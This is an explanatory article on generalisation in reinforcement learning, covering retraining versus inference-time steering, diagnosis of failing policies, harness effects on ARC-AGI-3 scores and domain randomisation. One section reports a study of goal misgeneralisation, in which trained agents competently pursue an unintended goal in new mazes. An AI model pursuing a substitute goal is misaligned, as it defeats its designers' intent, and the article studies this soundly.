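# Generalisation in reinforcement learning: retraining a policy or augmenting it at inference time

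## What intrinsic and extrinsic methods are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Its successes, according to Biedenkapp's *Contextual Intelligence*, include playing Atari games, magnetically controlling plasma in fusion reactors and navigating balloons in the stratosphere. The program usually learns in a simulator or under other limited conditions, and it often does badly when conditions change, sometimes even slightly. It can be retrained to cope with more conditions, or left unchanged and given an extra component that helps while it runs. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) calls remedies that change the training *intrinsic* and those that add something at run time *extrinsic*.

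### A grid world

FrozenLake, a common reinforcement learning benchmark, illustrates the field's basic terms. Its square grid represents a frozen lake, with one start cell, one goal cell, some holes, and safe ice everywhere else. The *agent* is what moves around the grid. At each step it receives an *observation* of its situation and takes one *action* (up, down, left or right). In the version Monteiro and colleagues use, the ice is not slippery, so every action moves the agent in the chosen direction. Reaching the goal gives a *reward* of 1, and every other step gives 0. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and stepping into a hole ends it.

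The *policy* is the function that maps an observation to the next action, or more exactly to a probability for each possible action. In deep reinforcement learning this function is a neural network, and its output depends on the network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it. The *return* of an episode is its total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less:

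$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at time $t$. An agent that reaches the goal on its twelfth step has a return of $\gamma^{11}$, while one that falls into a hole or walks in circles until time runs out has a return of 0.

*Training* means running many episodes and changing the weights to raise the average return. Monteiro and colleagues trained each of their FrozenLake policies for 20 million steps. *Inference*, also called test time or deployment, is using the trained policy to choose actions. The weights usually stay fixed during inference, and the policy is then called *frozen*.

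### Contexts and the generalisation gap

A policy trained on one FrozenLake map can succeed by repeating one safe route, but that route may no longer be safe if the holes move. The map layout is an example of a *context*, the settings that define one version of an environment. In other environments, the context might be a random seed or the friction of a floor. A difference between the contexts in training and those in use is called a *distribution shift*.

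The usual formal model for all this is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single environment in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The contextual version describes a family of them. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple with nine parts:

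$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s \mid c), p(c))$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | underlying states | the cell where the agent stands |
| $A$ | actions | up, down, left, right |
| $O$ | possible observations | for example, the number of the cell |
| $R$ | reward function | 1 at the goal, 0 otherwise |
| $T$ | transition function, which gives the probability of each next state | every move goes where the agent intends |
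| $C$ | possible contexts | the maps |
| $\phi$ | function that turns a state and a context into an observation | what the policy receives about cell and map |
| $p(s \mid c)$ | probability of each starting state in context $c$ | always the start cell |
| $p(c)$ | probability of each context | how often each map comes up |

The definition keeps the context fixed during an episode, because $T$ gives probability zero to any step that would change $c$. It leaves open whether the policy can tell which context it is in. If the policy observes only the cell number, it cannot distinguish two maps with holes in different places, so it must behave the same way on both. Biedenkapp gives an example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 exactly when they differ. No action earns the reward in both contexts, so if they are equally likely, every policy that does not know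 the context averages one half. A policy that also receives the context as an input can always choose the rewarded action.

Biedenkapp objects to the assumption that contexts stay fixed. A robot that leaves a paved path to let a pedestrian pass is suddenly on grass, with different friction, in the middle of its episode. The objection is a fair one for robots. The fixed context survives mainly because it gives a clean way to separate training from testing: choose one set of contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ for training and another, $C_{\text{test}}$, for the test. Monteiro and colleagues made 300 maps of each size and split them equally into training, evaluation and test sets. Write $J(\pi, C)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$, averaged over contexts drawn from $C$. The *generalisation gap* is then

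$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

Suppose an agent reaches the goal on 93 of 100 training maps and 60 of 100 test maps. With no discounting, its generalisation gap is 0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33.

A small generalisation gap doesn't always mean that a policy generalises well. An agent that steps into the nearest hole on every map has a gap of zero, and if the test maps are easier than the training maps, the gap can disappear even for a policy that has learned little it can use on new maps. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test return as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They acknowledge that a user might reasonably prefer a policy with a lower test return and a smaller gap when predictable results matter more than a high average.

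*Zero-shot generalisation* is how well a policy performs in contexts it did not see in training, without further training in those contexts or data from them. It can fail completely. One policy that Monteiro and colleagues trained on 8×8 maps averaged 0.79 on that size and practically zero on every smaller size they tried, though a person would surely find the smaller maps easier.

### The two definitions

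In the wording of Monteiro and colleagues, intrinsic methods "modify the training process to encourage broader generalization". Their examples are domain randomisation (training across environments whose physical or visual settings vary at random), curriculum learning (a rule that decides which environments come next in training) and new network architectures. The price is that the agent must train again, possibly with a larger network or more data. Extrinsic methods "augment existing policies at inference time without requiring retraining or additional training data". Their own system, ASK, is of this sort, since it consults a language model whenever a frozen policy is uncertain about its next move. (The word "intrinsic" here has nothing to do with "intrinsic reward", a bonus that some training algorithms generate for exploration.)

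An intrinsic remedy for the failing 8×8 policy would be to retrain it on maps of many sizes. An extrinsic remedy would leave the policy unchanged and add a component between it and the environment, perhaps a search routine that looks a few moves ahead for holes.

The distinction is less about what the finished system does than it may appear. Take a frozen policy $\pi$ and an addition $F$ that alters its choices. Together they form

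$$\pi'(\cdot \mid o) = F(o, \pi(\cdot \mid o))$$

which is again a function from observations to action probabilities, and so is itself a policy. It has a test return and a generalisation gap like any other. (If the addition keeps a memory of earlier steps, the combined policy depends on the history as well, which the formalism of Kirk and colleagues also permits.) Nobody could tell from the input-output behaviour of $\pi'$ alone whether it came from a new training run or from an old network with a helper attached. The difference lies in how someone produced it, and any test for sorting methods has to look there.

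### Other ways of sorting the same methods

The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are not standard. Monteiro and colleagues cite the survey by Kirk and colleagues when they describe intrinsic methods, but that survey divides methods into three different groups: those that make training more similar to testing, those that handle the remaining differences, and those that address optimisation problems specific to reinforcement learning. Domain randomisation belongs to the first group. The second group includes both regularisation, which is applied only during training, and techniques that adapt a policy during a test episode, so the survey's groups cannot each be matched to one of the two labels.

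*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) separates techniques that change only the training algorithm from techniques that change the environment or data from which the algorithm learns. Both kinds change training, so this division mostly separates intrinsic methods from one another. Korkmaz also defines a transformation that replaces the policy's action probabilities at each step, and a procedure that applies such a transformation to a trained policy. This procedure is formally an extrinsic method, but Korkmaz presents it as a way to assess how well a policy generalises, whereas Monteiro and colleagues want to improve the policy's performance.

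Biedenkapp divides policies by what they receive as input, which is also a choice about training. *Context-aware* policies get the context along with the state, and *context-oblivious* ones get only the state.

Robotics researchers have come closest to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic methods, though they use other names. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "training-time policy fine-tuning" with "inference-time policy steering". *PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that update a policy's weights from methods that guide its output while it runs. The policies in these papers learn mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but the question of what to do with an unreliable trained policy is the same. A more important difference is that fine-tuning starts from existing weights and typically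 uses examples of the task where the robot is failing. For their comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two policies on 50 demonstrations of the task. Domain randomisation and the other intrinsic methods on Monteiro's list can do without such data. Within reinforcement learning proper, *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same contrast, using the terms "training-time" and "test-time".

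### Placing a method

Most methods can be classified by which weights change, when they change, and with what data. A method is intrinsic if it changes the policy's own weights before deployment, and extrinsic if it works at inference and leaves those weights unchanged. The data shows whether the result is zero-shot and what the user must provide, but it does not affect whether a method is intrinsic or extrinsic.

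Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI described in 2019, is a clear example of an intrinsic method. Kirk and colleagues explain that it keeps adjusting the range of simulated environments in response to the agent's current performance. Training on these simulated episodes changes the policy's weights.

VLA-Pilot, by Li and colleagues, is a clear example of an extrinsic method. It works on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A separate multimodal language model uses the scene and the instruction to write a scoring function for actions. The frozen policy proposes 32 candidate actions. Over ten rounds, the system keeps high-scoring candidates, adds noise to them, and uses the policy to remove it, which yields new candidates close to what the policy would naturally produce. The robot then executes the best one.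 The method requires no data collection and doesn't change the weights of either model.

PPGuide is harder to classify. Its base policy generates actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps (a diffusion policy), and the method nudges those steps away from actions associated with failure. To identify those actions, Wang and colleagues run saved versions of the policy from various stages of its training, record whether each attempt succeeds, and train a separate classifier on the results. The policy stays frozen, but the method trains a new network on new data, so PPGuide is not extrinsic on a strict reading of "without requiring retraining or additional training data". That reading seems too strict, because it would exclude much of what robotics researchers mean by steering. Li and colleagues note that earlier steering methods typically train the *verifier*, the component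 that scores candidate actions. ASK itself has an uncertainty threshold that its designers tuned by automated search. It is more useful to apply the definition to the policy's own weights and to count the training of any added component as extra work the method requires.

Methods that share most of their components can also differ in whether they change the policy's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained a *critic*, a network $Q(s, a, c)$ that estimates the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$ and context $c$. They used it first in an extrinsic method, which leaves the policy frozen, samples $N$ actions from it, and executes the one with the highest $Q$. They also used it in an intrinsic method, which updates the policy's weights so that it produces actions with a high $Q$. The intrinsic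 method performed significantly better on their robot tasks. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance*, by contrast, steering a policy at test time with the gradient of a critic beat most training-time methods and was slightly better than the best of them. Whether a method is intrinsic or extrinsic therefore does not by itself predict which will perform better.

Some methods are both intrinsic and extrinsic. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026), for example, combines two minutes of fine-tuning with steering from a demonstration. At least one well-known method, policy adaptation during deployment (PAD), is neither. Hansen and colleagues published it in 2021, and it uses test-time training. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the original form of this technique, in which an image classifier predicted how far an unlabelled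 test image had been rotated and updated its weights on that task before classifying the image. PAD similarly updates the policy's internal representations during the test episode, using a task that needs no reward or labels. It isn't extrinsic, because it changes the policy's own weights, and it doesn't meet Monteiro and colleagues' definition of "intrinsic", because it does so after deployment has begun.

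### What is in dispute

People choosing between the two approaches disagree mainly about computation, safety guarantees and adaptability. An extrinsic method avoids another training run, which saved a lot of computation in the experiments of *Lever* (2026) when a library of existing policies covered the new task. However, the added component needs computation whenever it acts, and some techniques need a great deal. Kirk and colleagues point out that engineers would probably have to repeat verification and auditing after each update to a policy, which is a reason to leave the weights alone, but a component that can overrule a verified policy can also overrule it wrongly. Users can adjust or replace an added component without changing the policy. Li and colleagues observe, though, that choosing among a policy's proposals doesn't help when none of them is good, in which case users need a method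 that can produce new behaviour, by retraining or otherwise.

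## Finding out why a trained policy fails in new conditions

The choice between steering a policy and retraining it depends on why the policy fails. A low test score isn't enough to identify the reason. On a new FrozenLake map, an agent that wanders aimlessly and an agent that walks straight to the wrong cell both have a return of 0. Telling them apart requires carefully chosen test contexts and some checks on the frozen policy.

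### Training, validation and test contexts

Developers need three separate sets of contexts. They use the training set to change the policy's weights. They use the validation set to make choices, such as which saved version of the policy to keep or how uncertain the policy must be before ASK queries its language model. They use the test set only for the final measurement.

Extrinsic methods need separate validation and test contexts as much as intrinsic ones do. A developer who tries fifty uncertainty thresholds on the test maps and reports the best result has fitted the threshold to those maps, even though the policy's weights haven't changed. Once someone has watched the policy fail on a test map and designed a remedy based on what they saw, that map belongs in the validation set.

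The test set must also be large enough. An agent that reaches the goal on 60 of 100 test maps has a success rate of 0.60 with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} \approx 0.05$, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. An increase to 64 after applying a remedy is very weak evidence that the remedy works. Running the original and modified agents on the same maps, and counting the maps where only one succeeds, usually gives a more sensitive comparison.

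### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

A test's difficulty depends on where its contexts lie relative to the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which each context consists of a friction coefficient $f$ and a gravity strength $g$. During training, one of the two ranges from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. On a graph, these contexts form two adjacent sides of a square, so the policy never experiences low friction and low gravity together.

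| Test context $(f, g)$ | Relation to training | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) and (1, 1) | training included these exact pairs | interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) | training included each value, but never these pairs | recombination, or "combinatorial interpolation" |
| (0.2, 0.5) | friction is outside its training range | extrapolation in one factor |
| (1.1, 1.5) | both values are outside their training ranges | extrapolation in both factors |

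Kirk and colleagues also define recombination geometrically, as the part of the training set's convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains every training context) that lies outside the training set itself. This definition doesn't fit their own example. The training contexts there lie on two adjacent sides of a square, so their hull is a triangle in which $f + g \ge 1.5$. The two recombined contexts in the table add up to 1 and 1.4, so they would be extrapolation under the geometric definition. A simpler definition is that a test is recombination when each factor's value is within its training range but the combination is new. Recombined contexts can still be at very different distances from the training set. The nearest training context is 0.05 away from (0.95, 0.95) but 0.5 away from (0.5, 0.5).

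If the policy fails only on recombined contexts, the natural remedy is to vary friction and gravity together in training, which Kirk and colleagues expect to make generalisation easier. Extrapolation is harder, especially for factors whose values have no natural order, such as game modes. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning policy to cope with values entirely outside its training. They think it would need prior knowledge, strong built-in assumptions about how contexts vary, or adaptation during use. A developer who can simulate the new values can instead widen the training range to include them.

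The FrozenLake policy that failed on maps smaller than 8×8 was extrapolating in this sense, because it had trained on only one size.

### What procedurally generated benchmarks cannot isolate

In many benchmarks, experimenters can't set friction or any other factor directly. They choose only random seeds, and a program builds a level from each one (procedural content generation). Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues list, 21 use this technique. One is OpenAI's Procgen, a set of arcade-style games. Its standard protocol is to train a policy on 200 levels for 25 million steps and test it on the full range of levels. A large generalisation gap shows that the policy has overfitted to the 200 training levels. It doesn't show whether layout or appearance caused the failures, because the levels vary in both.

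An experimenter who controls only the seeds can vary how many levels the policy trains on, but nothing else. Some researchers train on all but a few seeds and test on those few. Kirk and colleagues think this tests little more than whether the policy has memorised its levels. It is also hard to confirm that a generated test level contains a new combination of features.

Labelling the levels afterwards helps somewhat. On FrozenLake, an experimenter could count the holes on each validation map, measure its shortest safe route, and see which maps produce the failures. This yields only correlations, since maps with more holes also tend to have longer routes. Changing one factor while keeping the others at their training values is better, and some environments allow this. Obstacle Tower generates its layouts at random but lets the experimenter control visual features, and MiniHack lets the experimenter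 specify an entire level or leave parts of it to the generator.

### Four causes and how to check for them

Two checks should come first. One is to rerun the policy in its training contexts, using the software that will run it in deployment. If it fails there too, the likely problem is a bug or insufficient training. The other is to confirm that the failing contexts can be solved. Kirk and colleagues point out that randomly placed blocks can make a maze unsolvable, and the same is true of randomly placed holes.

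If the policy passes both controls, there are four main possibilities:

| Cause | Check | Result that suggests it | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy never learned the behaviour | sample many attempts in a failing context | no attempt succeeds, or no more than with random actions | retraining, or a planner that finds its own actions |
| The policy can produce the behaviour but rarely selects it | sample many attempts in a failing context | some attempts succeed, clearly more than with random actions | steering, if a verifier can recognise good actions |
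| The policy cannot observe what it needs | look for contexts that give the same observations but require different actions | such contexts exist | an extra input or a memory |
| The policy competently pursues the wrong goal | put the intended goal and a plausible substitute in different places | the agent reliably reaches the substitute | retraining in contexts that separate the two goals |

Sampling works because a stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action. A developer can run it 100 times in the same context, drawing each action at random from those probabilities, to get different attempts. A policy that outputs a single fixed action needs added noise. If a few attempts succeed, the policy can already produce the behaviour, and picking the best of $N$ proposals may be enough to obtain it.

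A complete lack of success is less conclusive. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, all 100 fail with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.03, so 100 failures are strong evidence only against success rates above roughly 3%. Successes can also be misleading, because an agent that moves at random will sometimes reach the goal of a small map, so the table compares the policy with random actions.

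A successful sample doesn't guarantee that steering will work in deployment. A developer can reset a simulator after every failed attempt, but a robot that has dropped a glass can't try again, so the verifier must recognise a good action before the robot carries it out.

If no attempt succeeds, the developer can train a copy of the policy directly in some of the failing contexts and then remove those contexts from the test set. If the copy learns the task, the network is capable of it and the original policy probably lacked the right experience, so more varied training is promising. If the copy also fails, a different network or learning algorithm may work better.

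Sampling can give the wrong diagnosis when the policy lacks information. In Biedenkapp's two-context example, a policy that can't see the context and picks at random succeeds half the time. No rule for choosing among its proposals can average more than one half unless the rule has information about the context, even though the policy looks as if it has the right behaviour and needs only steering. It is therefore worth checking what the policy can observe before building a verifier.

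One way to check whether a policy's inputs contain enough information about the context is to train a separate classifier to predict the context from them. If the classifier does no better than chance on validation contexts, the information is probably missing, and the policy needs another input. Sometimes the information is spread over several steps. A single camera image may not show how slippery a floor is, but the robot's last few movements might, and a policy with a memory could use them. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the simulator for context information, because it can provide the exact friction during training, but this value usually isn't available in the real world.

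### When the policy pursues the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. It can arise when pursuing any of several goals would earn the agent the same reward in training. Suppose an agent always trains in mazes that contain one object, a red cross, and gets a reward for reaching it. The agent would earn full reward by heading for red crosses, crosses of any colour, or anything red, so which of these it has learned can't be inferred from the training return.

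*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how goal generalisation depends on an agent's training history, using over 100 training pipelines and over 250 test environments. The agents navigated 8×8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and all other steps gave −0.1. For the main analysis, Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal object, producing another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

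Each test maze contained one of 276 possible pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. For each pair, Brown and Young ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They treated these frequencies as the agent's preferences.

The preferences turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a score $s$ to each object for each agent, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

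$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. The training reward did not require this consistency, since the agents had trained with only one object in the maze.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned a much weaker preference for the new feature. An agent that trained on a red cross and then on a red ring would therefore learn less about rings than if its first goal had been another colour. Reversing the order of two such stages could significantly change the final preferences.

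These results suggest that a short extra stage of training may not remove a wrong goal. Training a new policy from the start, in contexts where the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different places, seems safer but takes more computation. However, the evidence comes from small agents in simple mazes, and larger systems may behave differently.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model represents the agent with a few variables and, at each training stage, adjusts them step by step in the direction that would earn more reward. They report that it predicts well, even for types of pipeline they had not used to fit it. If this held for more realistic agents, developers could identify risky training sequences before running them.

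For an existing policy, the most useful part of the study is its method of measurement, which records where the agent goes as well as how much reward it gets. Extrinsic methods that rely on uncertainty, such as ASK, can miss wrong goals because a policy may have low uncertainty about its route to the wrong object. A planner or verifier that scores actions by the intended goal doesn't depend on the policy's uncertainty, and redirecting the policy may be enough because it can already navigate.

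### What a score measures

A test score may also depend on more than the policy. When a language model acts as an agent, a program called a *harness* manages its inputs, memory and tools. If $h$ is the full history of an episode and $g(h)$ is the part that the harness passes on, the combined system is

$$\pi'(\cdot \mid h) = \pi(\cdot \mid g(h))$$

Changing $g$ can change the system's score while the weights of $\pi$ stay the same.

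The difference can be large, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* showed in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. GPT-6 Astra is a language model that OpenAI trained partly by reinforcement learning. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can still use its earlier work.

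Those two figures are each harness's best result, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with that context management, far above the standard harness's best result of 62.7%. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

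OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this finding. Of the four causes, this is the one where the model can't observe what it needs, and fixing it required no retraining.

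Astra's weights must account for a good part of these scores, though not all, so the title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same kind of help, although the comparison is rough because the sets of games differed. TNW is right to object to another comparison, which appeared in much of the launch coverage, including its own. That coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the standard harness, so both the model and the harness had changed. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%.

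Newer results show the same dependence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a provider's adapter. Strands Agents, which develops its own harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose listed score is 30.16%. This would be the strongest evidence yet that the harness matters, but it is a developer's claim about its own product and would need independent confirmation on games that the developers had not used to tune the harness.

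Comparing policies with the harness fixed, and harnesses with the policy fixed, separates the two contributions. The same approach works for robots. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the company Robocurve had Astra control robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, 5 of 10 attempts succeeded. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for another model response. All 10 attempts then succeeded, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts per version is a small sample, but the model was the same throughout, so retraining it would have been an expensive way to fix a problem in the control software.

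## Retraining on varied environments: domain randomisation and curricula

When a policy fails because its training was too narrow, developers can retrain it on a wider range of conditions. *Domain randomisation* draws those conditions at random from a distribution the developer sets in advance. A *curriculum* changes which conditions come up as training proceeds, usually to give the agent more practice where it can still improve. Both methods require choosing which conditions to include and how often each should appear, and a bad choice can leave the policy unable to do the task.

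### How domain randomisation works

Suppose a robot arm has learned to push a box across one simulated floor but fails on real floors. The developer chooses which parameters to vary, such as the floor's friction, the box's weight and the strength of the motors, and gives each one a range. At the start of every training episode, a program draws a value for each parameter, usually with equal probability across its range, and builds a simulated environment with those values. The policy then trains in that environment as usual, with the same reward function in every episode. According to *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019), the hope is that the policy will treat the real world as "just another variation".

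Write $c$ for the values drawn in one episode and $p(c)$ for the distribution that the developer chose. The aim is then to find

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)} \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1}\right]$$

The inner expectation is the policy's average return in one environment, and the outer one averages that return over environments. A condition that $p(c)$ never produces doesn't affect the result, and a rare one affects it very little.

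Tobin and colleagues popularised domain randomisation in 2017. They trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random textures and lighting, and it could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They used supervised learning, but other researchers soon applied the idea to reinforcement learning policies and randomised physical parameters as well as visual ones.

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that randomising colours or textures shouldn't affect what the agent does, whereas randomising the dynamics often should. For example, a robot should push a box the same way whatever the colour of the walls, but it may need to push harder on carpet than on ice.

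### Why wide ranges produce cautious policies

Suppose the best push is 1 on ice and 3 on carpet, and the loss is the squared difference between the actual push and the best one. A policy that cannot tell the surfaces apart must use the same push $a$ on both. If they come up equally often, its average loss is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-3)^2$$

This is lowest at $a = 2$, where the policy loses 1 on each surface. A policy trained only on ice would choose $a = 1$, losing nothing on ice and 4 on carpet. Randomisation therefore reduces the loss on carpet from 4 to 1 but raises the loss on ice from 0 to 1.

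If the range widens so that the best pushes are 0 and 4, the policy still pushes 2, but its loss on each surface is 4. With squared error, the best single push is the average of the best pushes for each surface, and the expected loss is their variance. Doubling the spread therefore quadruples the loss.

A push of 2 is a compromise, and the best compromise becomes more cautious when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If pushing too hard could send the box off a table, the developer might count that error four times as heavily. In the original example, the best single push then falls from 2 to 1.4, which is weak for carpet but lowers the risk of sending the box off the table on ice.

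Longer training can't help here because the policy lacks information, as in Biedenkapp's two-context example. If the policy could identify the surface, it could push 1 or 3 as needed and lose nothing.

The compromise also depends on what the developer optimises. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, describe two alternatives to the plain average. *Robust* training maximises return in the worst environment within a given set. *Distributionally robust* training assumes some knowledge of how often each environment occurs and maximises average return under the least favourable distribution consistent with it. Applied to the original squared-error example, the three objectives give different pushes:

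| Objective | Push | Loss on ice | Loss on carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest average loss, with ice in 75% of episodes | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| lowest average loss under the least favourable share of ice between 60% and 90% | 1.8 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| lowest loss on the worse surface | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues note that the distributionally robust version tends to give less conservative policies than the purely worst-case one, as it does in the example. It is a reasonable choice for a developer who knows roughly how common ice is, but the worst case may matter more for a robot that could injure someone on carpet.

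### Evidence on the width of the range

*Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation* (Zhao and Hospedales, 2020) measured the effect of the width of the randomisation ranges using five simulated robots, including a walker and a humanoid. It varied wind, gravity, friction, body mass and starting position, and controlled all the ranges with one number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the walker's mass varied by up to 25% in either direction.

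As $\epsilon$ grew, training return fell steadily. Return in a separate test environment first rose, because the policy had been trained on more varied conditions, and then fell. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, test return dropped quickly once $\epsilon$ exceeded about 0.5.

The ice and carpet example explains part of this decline, but Zhao and Hospedales emphasise noisy weight updates. The algorithm uses a limited number of episodes to estimate how to change the weights. Because episodes from very different environments imply very different changes, the estimates become noisy and learning becomes unstable. Their remedy, *peer-to-peer distillation*, trains two copies of the policy, each in its own randomly drawn environment. Each copy earns reward as usual but is penalised when its action probabilities differ from the other copy's. Test return stayed stable up to much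 wider ranges than with ordinary PPO, given the same total amount of experience. The copies received no extra information about their environment, so the improvement suggests that ordinary training had fallen well short of the best possible compromise.

Slaoui and colleagues isolated this learning problem more cleanly by changing only the background colour, which does not affect the right action. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, randomising over an eighth of all colours slowed learning. Randomising over half of them led to worse final performance, with scores that varied widely between colours. In a car-racing task, an agent trained on the full range of colours failed to learn. A policy that ignored the background could have performed optimally on every colour, so the failure lay entirely in the learning.

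They got better results by training on a single background and adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi} \, \lVert f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(\phi(s)) \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\phi(s)$ is the scene $s$ with its colours changed, and $f_\theta$ is the network's internal representation of a scene. The penalty is large when recolouring changes that representation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The resulting agents scored consistently across backgrounds, even though they had received rewards on only one during training.

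Slaoui and colleagues also proved that the difference in return between two appearances is at most

$$\frac{2 r_{\max} K}{(1-\gamma)^2} \, \lVert \phi_1 - \phi_2 \rVert_\infty$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $K$ measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities react to a visual change. This explains why reducing the reaction should help, but the bound is loose. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, two returns can never differ by more than 200, and the formula gives a smaller number only if $K \lVert \phi_1 - \phi_2 \rVert_\infty$ is below 0.01.

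The penalty suits only differences that the developer knows are irrelevant. If it covered the difference between ice and carpet, it would train the network to discard the information the policy needs to choose the right push.

### Automatic and active randomisation

Developers rarely know the right ranges in advance. Mehta and colleagues describe the usual practice as trial and error, in which someone adjusts the ranges and retrains the policy if it fails on the real robot, often without learning why it failed. They also cite evidence that the training needed can grow exponentially with the number of randomised parameters.

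OpenAI's *automatic domain randomisation* adjusts the ranges of simulation parameters during training. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI started with a single, non-randomised simulated environment. In some episodes, the algorithm set one parameter to the edge of its current range and recorded the policy's performance. It widened the range if average performance at that edge was above an upper threshold, and narrowed the range if average performance was below a lower threshold. The policy therefore met harder conditions only once it could handle the current ones, which makes the method a curriculum as well as a form of randomisation.

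The system trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand then solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 rotations to undo, but in only 20% when it took 26. A conventional algorithm worked out the rotations, and the policy only had to carry them out. The transfer from simulation to a real robot was impressive, but few developers can afford training on that scale.

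*Active* domain randomisation, the method of Mehta and colleagues, keeps the overall ranges fixed and learns which parts of them to sample more often. (Both methods have the abbreviation ADR, which is a common source of confusion.) Each round has four steps:

1. A sampler proposes parameter values, and the policy runs both in the resulting environment and in a reference environment with default values.
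2. A classifier, the *discriminator*, tries to tell from the agent's recorded behaviour which environment it was in.
3. The sampler earns more reward when the discriminator can tell easily, so it learns to propose environments where the policy behaves unusually.
4. The policy trains on the proposed environments, using the task's ordinary reward.

As the policy improves in a difficult region, its behaviour there becomes harder to distinguish from its behaviour in the reference environment, so the sampler shifts to other regions.

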